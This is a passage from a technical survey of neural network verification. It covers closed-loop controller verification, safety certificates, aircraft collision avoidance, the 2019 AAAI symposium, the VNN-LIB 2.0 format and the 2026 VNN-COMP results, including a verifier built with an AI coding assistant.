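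Ivanov and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must first back up the opposite slope. The usual standard for success is an average reward of at least 90 over 100 runs. They tried to prove a reward of at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4, for a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons. The network acts very differently across that range, which makes the enclosures loose, so they divided the range into 13 intervals. Verisig proved the property for 12 of them in about three hours in total. It failed on the interval from −0.6 to −0.59, and a simulation from −0.6 gave a reward of only 88. That interval is a twentieth of the range, so an average over random starts would hardly reveal the fault.

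In a second test, they proved that a simulated quadrotor starting within 5 centimetres of its planned path stays within 0.32 metres of it in each direction. The proof took about seven and a half hours.

### Controllers with memory

A recurrent network keeps some internal values from one step to the next, so the same observation can lead to different actions at different times. In the session that included Verisig, Michael Akitunde, Andrea Kevorchian, Alessio Lomuscio, Lalit Maganti and Edoardo Pirovano presented "Verification of RNN-based neural systems". They handle agents controlled by recurrent ReLU networks by unrolling the network over a fixed number of steps, with one copy of the network per step, and each copy passes its internal values to the next. For example, a memory neuron m_t = ReLU(x_t + 0.5·m_(t−1)) becomes three ordinary neurons in sequence over three steps.

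Unrolling a recurrent network over a fixed number of time steps produces a network without memory, which an exact solver can check together with the agent's environment. The result holds only for runs of up to that length, and longer runs make the problem harder. For example, 20 memory neurons unrolled over 50 steps become 1,000 ReLUs.

### What the tools solved in 2026

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify physical systems, with a category for neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the category's eighth edition, in which four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 benchmarks. The table lists some of the results.

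| Plant | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car behind another that brakes | keep a safe distance for 5 s | all four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor with 12 state variables | reach and hold a set height | CORA proved it in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes; JuliaReach could not |
| Simplified aeroplane | stay within limits for 2 s | three tools found a violation |
| Robot near an obstacle, ordinary training | avoid the obstacle and reach the goal | CORA proved it in 412 s, CROWN-Reach in 135 s |
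| The same robot, robust training | the same | all four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | be upright and still after 8 s | CORA proved it for a smaller set of starting states |
| Spacecraft docking | obey a speed limit that depends on distance | no tool settled it |

Together the tools settled 10 of the 12 benchmarks, though one of the 10, a collision-avoidance system, required simplifying the pilot's behaviour. The outcomes were almost the same as in 2025. The main change was that JuliaReach had become two to four times faster on several benchmarks.

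The networks are small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, but much of the difficulty comes from the control loop. The controller of the balanced pole acts every 0.02 seconds, so errors can accumulate over 500 steps in a ten-second run. The docking problem has only four state variables and fairly simple equations, and the spacecraft behaves well in simulations, but CORA's computed set grows uncontrollably. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the speed limit, the competition's only nonlinear specification.

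Assumptions about time can also change the verification result. Three of the tools hold the network's output constant until its next scheduled update, while immrax models the network as responding continuously. On a benchmark with a single pendulum, those three tools proved the property and immrax found a violation.

Akinwande and colleagues instead advance the plant in discrete steps and extend branch and bound to the whole loop. Their verifier, CLIPPER, combines copies of the network with linear bounds on the plant's equations into one computation that covers every time step. It can split on a neuron, as ordinary verifiers do, or on the plant's state at any step. For example, it can split the range of possible cart positions at step 2 and follow each half separately from there. On the two benchmarks they tried, splitting intermediate states as well as starting states made the final set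 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only starting states into the same number of pieces.

Akinwande and colleagues ran CLIPPER on 12 instances from the 2025 competition. It certified six of the eight whose specifications hold in discrete time, and it computed reachable sets for the four whose specifications fail. CORA, the next best tool, produced results for eight instances. CLIPPER was usually faster, but CORA was much faster on a unicycle and on the robot near an obstacle. They think the reason is wrapping, because CLIPPER reports its sets as boxes and these vehicles turn. Three of the four specifications that failed, including the one for the single pendulum, had passed in the competition's continuous-time version. A proof about a discrete model therefore may not apply to the continuous system that the model approximates.

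### Certificates in place of simulation

Reachability analysis covers a limited time, and its errors usually grow with that time. A safety certificate, also called a barrier function, avoids both problems. It is a function b of the state that meets three conditions:

- b is at most 0 at every starting state.
- b is positive at every unsafe state.
- If b is at most 0 now, it is still at most 0 after one step.

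For the cart, b = −x1 works. It is negative at all the starting positions and equals 0.2 at the wall. If x1 is zero or more, the next position, 0.5·x1, is also zero or more. This proves that the cart never hits the wall, which could not be proved with boxes for even three steps. The third condition involves only one step, so a verifier can check the network, the plant's equations and b together as a single computation.

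A Lyapunov function can prove stability, the property that the plant settles at a target. The function is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it must fall at every step. When the cart is to the right of the mark, V = x1² falls to a quarter of its value at each step. When the cart is to the left, y is 0, so the cart stays where it is and V does not fall. A verifier would return such a position as a counterexample, which is correct in this case because the controller never brings the cart back from the left.

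Researchers often use a small network as the Lyapunov function V and train it alongside the controller, adding the verifier's counterexamples to the training data. They usually exclude a small area around the target, where the decrease in V approaches zero and is hard to prove. The proof normally applies to the region where V is below some limit, which the plant cannot leave because V keeps falling. Failing to find a suitable function does not prove that the system is unstable, and checking one can take a lot of computation, as in the benchmark on learned controllers in the section on case splitting.

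### Collision avoidance and safe regions

For aircraft, the physics of flight can supply such a certificate. At the symposium, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) presented *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, which studies VerticalCAS, a simplified system that advises pilots to climb or descend. VerticalCAS has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. A near-collision means that the other aircraft comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

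An advisory is safe if following it for the whole encounter prevents a near-collision. This is stricter than necessary because the system issues new advice every second. Julian and colleagues therefore used a weaker condition. An advisory is "safeable" if, after the aircraft follows it for one second, the strongest available change of advice can still prevent a near-collision. If the system gives safeable advice whenever such advice exists, an encounter that starts in a safeable region never becomes a near-collision. The closed-loop claim can therefore be proved by checking single outputs, to show that no network gives unsafeable advice when safeable advice exists.

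The boundaries of these regions are curved because an aircraft under constant acceleration follows a parabola. Reluplex accepts only linear constraints, so Julian and colleagues replaced the curves with straight segments that slightly enlarge the unsafeable region, then cut the region into small slices. This produced 42,032 queries, which took Reluplex 11 hours on nine parallel threads. Reluplex found counterexamples for 3,957 of them, or 9.4 per cent. About two-thirds of these involved "clear of conflict". In a separate test, finer segments did not change the number of counterexamples.

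Some of these counterexamples were serious, such as a "clear of conflict" advisory when a collision was imminent. Many others occurred where the region that requires climbing meets the region that requires descending. A network can meet the requirement there only by switching its advisory at exactly one point, which an approximation learned from data will almost never do. Julian and colleagues concluded that the requirement was too strict and began to explore a version that allows some margin around the switch.

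Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, used reachability analysis to follow all the ways an encounter could develop. They proved that systems inspired by ACAS X were safe as long as the aircraft's movements stayed within stated limits. With wider limits, some encounters became potentially unsafe.

The pilot's response matters in the same way in the 2026 competition, which included a version of VerticalCAS with smaller networks. In one case, the pilot's aircraft starts about 130 feet above the intruder and descends at 22.5 feet per second. The property requires the aircraft to stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for the first ten seconds. The tools proved that it holds if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, and found a violation if the pilot always chooses the worst. The violation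 isn't a near-collision, because during those ten seconds the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing their horizontal separation.

### Steering by camera

All these controllers receive the plant's state as a few numbers. A camera-based controller receives an image, and no formula describes which images a camera on a runway can produce. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained an image generator and joined it to the controller, as described earlier for classifiers.

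The test case was a light aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second, with a camera on its right wing. The controller network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, and a fixed formula converts the two estimates into a steering angle. The image generator takes the true distance and heading, plus two latent variables between −1 and 1 that are meant to represent other differences between images, such as which part of a dashed centre line is visible. The joined network therefore has four inputs instead of the image's 128 pixel values.

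Katz, Corso and colleagues divided the possible distances and headings into small cells. For each cell, they used a verifier to compute the range of steering angles over all values of the latent variables, then used the aircraft's equations to find the cells it could reach next. They marked every cell off the runway as unsafe, then repeatedly marked any cell from which the aircraft might reach an unsafe one. The unmarked cells are guaranteed safe. The researchers proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and approaches the centre within a few seconds, for every image that the generator can produce.

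The result therefore depends on how well the generator covers the images a real camera would take. To estimate that coverage, they used a verifier to find the generated image closest to each training image. But the training images came from a flight simulator and showed 200 metres of one runway, so a close match does not establish that the generator covers another runway or a wet night. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) describes two simplifications that made the proof feasible: the 200 by 360 colour images were reduced to greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels, and a smaller network that imitates the original generator replaced it. The proof also assumes that the aircraft moves exactly as its equations predict.

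In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues studied an Audi network that suggests the next point a car should drive to. They trained a small classifier to recognize, from the values in one of the network's last layers, whether the road bends to the right. Instead of generating images, they started from the range of values seen in training, so a verifier only had to analyse the layers after that one. While the car drives, a monitor must raise a warning if any value leaves this range.

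With this method they proved that the network's suggested steering is never far to the left when the road bends right, but they could not prove that it is never straight ahead. The proof does not cover right-hand bends that the classifier fails to recognize. For some conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the classifier was barely better than chance, probably because the network's last layers no longer contain that information. The method also checks one output at a time, so it does not prove that the car stays on the road.

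Recent work on closed-loop systems aims for better image models. On an emergency-braking benchmark with greyscale images, the method of Cai and colleagues left 38 per cent of the starting states unresolved. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett resolved all of them with the same image generator. They first searched for failures by simulation, then combined several kinds of reachability analysis, including one that works backwards from the unsafe states.

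They also replaced the generator's latent variables, which had no physical meaning, with measurable conditions such as lighting, so that it is clear which conditions a proof covers. Their image model reproduced unseen simulated images more accurately than earlier generators with up to 130 times as many parameters. They used it to resolve more than 80 per cent of the starting states on the colour version of the benchmark, either by proving a region safe or by finding a crash in it. Nobody had previously reported results for that version.

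## The 2019 AAAI symposium and what came of it

The symposium on Verification of Neural Networks took place at Stanford University from 25 to 27 March 2019. It was one of nine meetings in the spring series that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held that year. Clark Barrett of Stanford, a co-author of Reluplex, chaired it with Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London, whose group works on controllers with memory. The programme committee consisted of Nina Narodytska and five researchers whose work appears in earlier sections: Guy Katz (Reluplex), Luca Pulina (the 2010 robot-arm study), Xiaowei Huang (exhaustive search around an image), Susmit Jha (Sherlock) and Martin Vechev (AI2).

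The organizers complained in their announcement on AAAI's symposium page that results were scattered across the formal verification, security and privacy, systems, and AI communities. They wanted to present recent work, discuss the main difficulties, collect benchmarks for the whole community and encourage collaboration. They also accepted papers already published elsewhere, after a light review.

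### The programme

The programme had two invited talks, 18 other talks, a panel and a closing discussion. The chairs' account, in *Reports of the AAAI 2019 Spring Symposium Series* (Baldini, Barrett and colleagues, 2019), groups the work under three themes.

The first was techniques and tools. Suman Jana spoke on training verifiable networks and Krishnamurthy Dvijotham on dual bounds. Other speakers presented the exact solvers Marabou and Sherlock; RecurJac, which bounds a network's slopes; and a method that splits the input region only where the specification requires it. The chairs noted that many of the tools relied on mixed-integer programming.

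Robustness was the second theme. Tommaso Dreossi and colleagues offered a common definition of it, Sumeet Singh and colleagues trained networks to have a provable margin, and Nathanaël Fijalkow proposed asserting robustness over the images a generator can produce. The chairs considered robustness especially valuable because it is often hard to specify what other properties a network should satisfy.

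The third theme was closed-loop systems, with talks on Verisig, aircraft collision avoidance, recurrent controllers, and reachability analysis from Taylor Johnson's group at Vanderbilt.

Two of the talks were surveys. Changliu Liu and colleagues sorted the existing algorithms by three basic operations. Reachability methods such as AI2 compute the set of possible outputs layer by layer. Optimization methods treat the network as constraints and look for the worst output. Search methods divide the problem into cases, and most use one of the other two operations on each case, as Reluplex does with linear programs. The group also wrote simple versions of the algorithms in one programming language and ran them on the same problems. This was useful because the original programs had different input formats, and their developers had tested them on different networks.

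Francesco Leofante, Narodytska, Pulina and Armando Tacchella surveyed the field from the perspective of automated reasoning. Their survey explains the solvers that verification researchers had adopted, such as SMT and mixed-integer solvers, and classifies the verifiers built on them.

### Compiling a network into a circuit

Arthur Choi, Weijia Shi, Andy Shih and Adnan Darwiche gave a talk on a different kind of verification, for binarized networks, whose weights and neuron outputs each take only two values. If the inputs are binary too, such as black and white pixels, the network is a Boolean function. A program can in principle rewrite that function as a circuit that makes many questions about the network easy to answer.

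For example, suppose a neuron has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if at least two of them are 1. A program that reads the inputs one by one only has to keep count of the 1s. An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) is a flowchart of this process. Here it has one node for each combination of position and count. With n inputs of equal weight, it needs at most n(n + 1)/2 nodes. For 256 pixels, that is 32,896 nodes, even though there are 2^256 possible images. If the weights are larger whole numbers, the diagram also grows with the size of the weights.

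Working backwards from the end of the diagram gives the number of inputs that produce an output of 1, here 4 out of 8. A similar pass gives the fewest bits that must be flipped to change the output for a given input. This is two for 000 and 111 and one for the other six inputs, so the average is 1.25. This average measures the robustness of the whole network, whereas the verifiers in earlier sections check one region at a time. For images, however, nearly all the inputs in the average are meaningless noise.

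The hard step is combining the diagrams of all the neurons into one, which may be exponentially larger than its parts. The hardness theorem implies that no method can avoid this in general, because building such a circuit quickly would make verification quick too. The group also used sentential decision diagrams, which can be much smaller than OBDDs. In later experiments on handwritten digits, the group compiled two very accurate networks trained on the same data and found that their robustness differed greatly.

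The earlier paper *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* took a more conventional approach. It translates a binarized network exactly into a Boolean formula and gives the formula to a SAT solver. This avoids building a large circuit, but the solver has to search again for every new question.

### Learning an automaton

The full circuit of a larger network may be too big to build. In a second talk, Shih, Darwiche and Choi therefore described the network only within a region, for example all images that differ from a given one in a few pixels. They adapted an algorithm by Dana Angluin for learning a finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols one at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. The learner repeats two steps:

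1. It runs the network on chosen inputs and builds an automaton that agrees with the results.
2. It asks a SAT solver for an input in the region on which the automaton and the network differ. Any such input shows that the automaton needs more states.

When the solver proves that no such input exists, the automaton describes the network exactly within the region, and researchers can use it to count counterexamples. In the running example with A's constant score at 1.99, an ordinary verifier shows only that the property is false. Counting would also show how common the violations are, the discrete equivalent of finding that they fill one four-hundredth of the square.

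Other researchers used both ideas, mostly for purposes other than proving robustness. Work connected with the published version, *Verifying binarized neural networks by Angluin-style learning* (Choi, Darwiche and Shih, 2020), includes BDD4BNN, a tool that uses decision diagrams for quantitative analysis. *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks*, by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, contrasts this analysis with the usual question of whether any violation exists. *Compiling Neural Network Classifiers into Boolean Circuits for Efficient Shap-Score Computation*, by Bertossi and León, uses compiled circuits to explain predictions through Shap scores, which divide the responsibility for a prediction among the inputs. Computing the scores from the circuit was much faster than running the network repeatedly. Darwiche's group was interested in explanation from the start, as the title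 of Shih's thesis, *Explaining Classifiers* (2019), indicates.

### Rules from recurrent networks

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, considered networks that read strings of symbols. An L∞ ball makes no sense for strings, so they measured change by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. Changing one symbol can change the right answer, so they used a finite automaton to check whether the altered string should keep the same label. For the photograph of the cracked metal part, a person has to make that check.

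Their test cases were the Tomita grammars, seven simple rules for accepting or rejecting strings of 0s and 1s. For each grammar, they calculated the average number of substitutions needed to turn an accepted string into a rejected one or the reverse. Grammar 1 accepts only strings of 1s. At length 14, the accepted string is one substitution away from rejection and a rejected string is about seven away from acceptance, so the average distance is 4. This average grows with length. Grammar 5 requires an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, and its average distance is always 1 for the even lengths they tested. Wang and colleagues found that grammars with smaller distances were harder to learn robustly.

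Grammar 5 also exposes a weakness in their definition of robustness. The definition considers only changes that preserve a string's label and go no further than the nearest string with a different label. Any single edit to a string that grammar 5 accepts produces one that it rejects, so there are no changed strings to check, and robustness at the original string only means classifying it correctly.

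When the true automaton is unknown, they extract one from the network:

1. Run the network on many strings and record the values of its hidden neurons after each symbol.
2. Group similar values into clusters, and treat each cluster as a state.
3. Count how often each symbol moves the network from one state to another, and keep the frequent transitions.
4. Reduce the result to the smallest equivalent automaton.

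This worked best on second-order networks, whose hidden values depend on products of the previous values and the current input. An earlier study, *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Giles, 2018), found that extraction from most networks got worse as grammars became more complex. Wang and colleagues checked networks against automata and found that only a few were robust.

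The word "verification" in their title overstates what they show. They measure how closely the extracted automaton matches the network on a test set, so the two may differ on other strings. An automaton extracted from a faulty network may also reproduce the fault, in which case checking against the automaton would not reveal it. Shih and colleagues avoid the first problem by using a SAT solver to check their automaton against the network.

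*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2018), a parallel paper at a machine-learning conference, applied Angluin's algorithm to recurrent networks. So two communities were already working on much the same problem with different tools, as the organizers had complained.

### Bounds on slopes

RecurJac, by Huan Zhang, Pengchuan Zhang and Cho-Jui Hsieh, bounds a network's Jacobian, the table that gives the slope of every output with respect to every input. In the running example, let s1 and s2 each be 1 when the corresponding neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive. The slope of B's score is s1 + s2 with respect to x1 and s1 − s2 with respect to x2. Over the whole square, the first slope lies between 0 and 2 and the second between −1 and 1. The first slope is never negative, which proves that B's score is monotone in x1.

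The ranges also give a Lipschitz bound, which under L∞ is the sum of the largest absolute slopes, 2 + 1 = 3. The true Lipschitz constant is 2, because the second slope is zero whenever the first is 2. In a deeper network, RecurJac works backwards from the output. At each layer, it bounds how fast the output can change with each neuron, using the bounds already computed for the following layer.

Bounds for a small region can be much tighter than bounds for the whole input space. Both neurons are inactive within a distance of 0.25 of (−0.5, 0), so the slopes there are zero and the margin stays at 2.5. Beyond that distance, a slope of at most 2 would guarantee the prediction up to 0.25 + 2.5/2 = 1.5, which is the true limit. The looser bound of 3 guarantees it only up to about 1.08, less than the 1.25 that the exact global constant gives.

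Huan Zhang also worked on CROWN and β-CROWN, and the library underlying α,β-CROWN can now bound Jacobians. But for ordinary robustness problems, the leading verifiers bound the margin directly.

### Asking a policy about itself

Michael Warren and Chris Serrano used a solver during training. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and learns from the rewards, and its policy is the network that chooses the actions. The agent normally learns only from situations it has encountered. In their method, introspection learning, the developer writes a question about the policy, such as whether it would steer outwards in any state close to the edge of the road. The solver searches for such states, and the training procedure can use them as additional examples without the agent having to drive off the road.

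The solver's answers also indicate how well training is going, since a policy with many bad states is not ready. Adding those states to the training data does not guarantee that the next version of the policy will have none. That guarantee requires the solver to find the same query unsatisfiable on the finished network.

The training of Lyapunov functions described in the last section uses a similar loop, but I cannot trace that work directly to this talk.

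 The competition that followed the symposium tests only finished networks.

### From the closing session to a competition

The symposium ended with an hour's discussion of benchmark formats. According to Baldini and colleagues, participants wanted a common collection of problems in a standard format, similar to the SMT-LIB library for SMT solvers, and Tacchella and Barrett agreed to lead the work. On 15 April, less than three weeks later, Barrett welcomed members to vnn-list, a mailing list for the field.

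Tacchella's group at the University of Genoa developed the format, VNN-LIB, with colleagues in Sassari. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, explain that it combines two existing languages. One file contains the network in ONNX, a format for exchanging trained models, and a second states the property in the language of SMT-LIB. One of their examples is a network that controls a car's acceleration. The property requires the suggested acceleration to stay between −3 and 1 when the car's speed, its speed relative to the car ahead and the distance between them are within set limits. The 2023 version did not yet support recurrent networks, the subject of two of the symposium's talks.

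Changliu Liu and Taylor Johnson, who had both presented work at Stanford, organized the first International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) in 2020. They modeled it on existing competitions for software and hybrid systems. In *VNN-COMP 2020 Call for Participation* (Johnson, 2020), they named progress on VNN-LIB as one of its goals and said there would be no rankings because the field was still new. VNN-COMP (2020) listed Marabou and Sherlock among the tools whose developers were interested in taking part. Lomuscio's group, now called SAIL, entered two verifiers and supplied three networks.

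The results were hard to compare. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reports that eight teams took part, only one of them in all three categories. Each team used its own computers, with 4 to 40 processors and 16 to 756 gigabytes of memory. In 2021 the organizers required ONNX and VNN-LIB files and ran every tool themselves on rented machines of similar cost. When tools contradicted each other that year, the organizers took the majority answer as correct. From 2022 a tool that claimed to have found a counterexample had to provide it in a standard format or lose points.

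### Did the symposium bring the field together?

On the VNN-COMP website, the competition's organizers list the symposium as the first event in the series and credit it with having "established the foundation for neural network verification evaluation". They count eight years up to 2026, although that year's competition was the seventh.

There is good evidence for a direct link between the symposium and the competition. Two of the symposium's speakers founded the competition, which adopted VNN-LIB, a result of the symposium's closing session. The workshop that hosted the competition in 2020 also reused the symposium's statement of purpose. *VNN20 Call for Papers and Benchmarks* (Johnson, 2020) invites researchers interested in "methods and tools providing guarantees about the behaviours of neural networks", the same words as in the 2019 announcement.

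The symposium followed other meetings of its kind. In July 2018 the Federated Logic Conference in Oxford had included a summit on machine learning and formal methods, and a workshop series called Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems (FoMLAS) was also under way. Its April 2019 call for papers was already for the second workshop, with Katz and Narodytska as chairs and Barrett on the programme committee. In 2020 the two groups planned separate workshops on consecutive days at the same conference, Computer Aided Verification.

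FoMLAS became the field's regular meeting, rather than the symposium. The competition presented its 2022 results there. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023), in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, place the 2023 edition at the sixth FoMLAS workshop. In 2024 the competition moved to the Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV). VNN-COMP's 2025 page calls SAIV a new conference, but Johnson, in *VNN-COMP'24 Final Call for Participation*, calls the 2024 meeting the seventh, so SAIV probably continues FoMLAS's numbering.

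The claim is therefore fair for shared benchmarks but too strong for the whole field. Mostly the same people were already meeting elsewhere, and after 2019 the successor events were held alongside a verification conference instead of an AI one, which did little to advance the aim of bringing the two communities together. Closed-loop systems, one of the symposium's three themes, remained in a separate competition, ARCH-COMP, whose 2025 results appear in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025). The verification competition did return to AAAI in January 2026, with a half-day session in Singapore that taught newcomers how to submit benchmarks and tools.

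### VNN-LIB 2.0

The first version of VNN-LIB spread quickly, but *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists four faults in it. The original format had no formal grammar, so solvers accepted incompatible variants. It could describe only one network with one input and one output. It could not specify which kind of numbers a solver should use. It also did not define precisely what a query meant, so nobody could prove a solver correct.

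Ann Roy and Allen Antony, two master's students of Matthew Daggitt at the University of Western Australia, worked on the new version with the original Italian team. In July 2025, Daggitt asked the mailing list for comments in *Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard*, and announced the finished standard that December in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025).

A query can now refer to several networks, or to several runs of one network. For instance, B's score in the running example is not monotone in x2. Without its version line and the limits on the inputs, a query that asks for a counterexample looks like this:

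```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [2]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U float32 [2])
  (declare-output V float32 [2]))
(assert (== X[0] U[0]))
(assert (<= X[1] U[1]))
(assert (< V[1] Y[1]))
```

Counting starts at zero, so X[1] is x2 in the first run and Y[1] is B's score. The assertions require x1 to be the same in both runs, x2 to be at least as high in the second run, and B's score to be lower in the second run. The inputs (0, −0.5) and (0, 0) satisfy them, with scores of 0.5 and 0.

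Under version 1.0, users had to merge two copies of the network into one ONNX file. The solver then could not recognize the copies as identical, so it could not reuse its bounds, and the merged file was not the one that would run in practice. The line "equal-to f" declares that the copies are identical. A similar declaration, "isomorphic-to", covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Queries can also name several inputs or outputs of a network, for example a picture and its metadata, and can place conditions on the values of hidden layers.

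Every variable has a numeric type, here 32-bit floating point, and a query may not compare or add numbers of different types. The meaning of a query was harder to define, because it depends on the ONNX file and ONNX has no formal definition. Roy and colleagues therefore list what any model format must provide, such as the function each network computes, and define VNN-LIB in terms of that list. A change to ONNX then requires a new description of ONNX but no new version of VNN-LIB. They also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, to make sure the standard is consistent.

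Existing verifiers need some changes to read the new files. Daggitt released libraries for C++, Python and Julia that do most of this work, and reported that they read queries between 2 and 1,000 times faster than the code in some existing solvers. The standard also defines a command that makes a verifier list the features it supports. VNN-LIB's public Solver Database installs each registered verifier and runs this command to collect the lists.

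## What verifiers could prove in 2026

Thirteen verifiers entered the July 2026 VNN-COMP, the yearly competition that grew out of the Stanford symposium. The best, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. The competition is the broadest comparison of current tools, but that percentage depends heavily on who chose the problems and how.

### Rules and results

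Ladner and colleagues define an instance as a network, a specification and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as one classifier with robustness specifications for 100 images. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits. These should total no more than six hours, but two benchmarks exceeded that in 2026. The limit was 20 seconds for each safeNLP instance and 100 seconds for each CIFAR-100 image, and it averaged 20 minutes for VGG-16, a large image classifier. Ten of the thirteen tools ran on a machine with a graphics processor.

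A proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. A tool that runs out of time or answers "unknown" gets nothing, and speed earns no bonus. The organizers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. On ACAS Xu, for example, three tools settled all 186 instances and earned 1,860 points each. A new tool from Vanderbilt, n2v, settled 118 and earned 1,180 points, for a score of 63.4. Because of this scaling, the 18 instances for VGG-16 count as much towards the final score as the 1,080 in safeNLP.

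The regular track contains the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for, so the highest possible score was 2,400. The other six benchmarks form an extended track. These are the regular-track results of the four best tools and of SuperSimple, which came ninth:

| Tool | Score | Instances settled | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
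| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

Konstantin Kaulen wrote SuperSimple as a deliberately basic baseline. It first runs a standard gradient attack. If the attack fails, it tries to prove the property with CROWN and then with α-CROWN, and if neither bound is tight enough, it returns "unknown". It never splits a problem into cases and it ran without a graphics processor, but it still settled 46 per cent of the instances. It found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27 per cent as many proofs, so the more elaborate methods are needed mainly for proofs.

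### Who chooses the problems

Nearly a third of the instances come from safeNLP, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. Excluding that benchmark lowers α,β-CROWN's share from 94 to 91 per cent and SuperSimple's from 46 to 32 per cent.

At least 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks came from people who also entered a tool, including seven from the α,β-CROWN team. There is little sign that the team favoured itself, since its tool settled 85 per cent of the instances in its own benchmarks and 97 per cent of those in the others. Letting participants propose and vote on benchmarks probably has a less direct effect, which is that they have little reason to propose a network that no tool can load, because it would earn nobody any points.

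Proposers also simplify networks until verifiers can handle them. The YOLO benchmark is based on a well-known system for finding objects in pictures, but its proposers replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one and used images of only 52 by 52 pixels. The benchmark on networks inside computer systems includes "learned indexes", which predict where a database stores a record. The original design uses a tree of networks, where the first network's prediction determines which one runs next. Verifiers could not easily handle that choice, so the proposers trained a single larger network instead.

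Filtering can also make a benchmark harder than ordinary use. The proposers of the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks removed the images for which plain CROWN already proves robustness, so SuperSimple proved nothing on either benchmark, although it found nearly all the known counterexamples. The percentages on these benchmarks do not estimate how often a verifier would succeed on a typical image.

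Other benchmarks hardly distinguish between tools. SuperSimple settled 149 of the 150 instances in a benchmark on malware detection. On a benchmark from the CORA team, which allowed about 30 seconds per instance, it settled 147 of 180, and the two leading tools settled 152 each. Most of those instances are either easy enough for a basic method or too hard for the best ones.

Teams can also tune their tools to the benchmarks. According to Kaulen and colleagues, teams in 2025 chose their settings before the organizers released the final test sets, but many benchmarks return every year with similar instances. NeuralSAT's developers say that their tool runs without such tuning. With the other tools, an engineer verifying a new network may get worse results than those in the competition. The organizers list reducing this tuning among their ideas for future editions.

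Of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN left unresolved, 205 come from seven benchmarks of image networks. The largest group, 77 instances, concerns small vision transformers.

### A verifier written with a coding assistant

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University developed Vibecheck, the runner-up in both tracks, in two months. They describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI system wrote the program from their instructions. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, mostly with the model Opus 4.8.

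The tool combines most of the methods described in earlier sections: bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and α-CROWN-style adjustable slopes. It also has its own branch-and-bound solver, which runs on graphics processors and which the team calls "maybe new". On 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks, it settled as many instances as α,β-CROWN. It fell furthest behind on traffic signs, where it settled 22 instances to α,β-CROWN's 36.

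Wehbe and Bak, with Eli Pregerson, also entered nnenum, an older verifier from the same laboratory. It came eleventh and settled 1,378 instances. Two months of work with a coding assistant had produced a far more capable tool than several years of work on nnenum. The comparison is not quite fair, because nnenum runs only on CPUs and accepts fewer kinds of network.

This result does not show that an AI system can build a verifier unaided. Bak has worked on verifiers for years and helps organize the competition. The main algorithms had already been published, and several rival tools had public source code. But turning those papers into a fast program now takes less labour, so small groups may be able to enter a field whose leading tool took many people several years to build.

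Nobody wrote Vibecheck by hand, which raises the question of whether its proofs are right. Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect result for it. It correctly settled all 100 encoded logic puzzles in a benchmark with known answers. It also had no incorrect results listed on a benchmark where the proposers had hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. On most other benchmarks, a wrong proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample.

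### What makes a network hard

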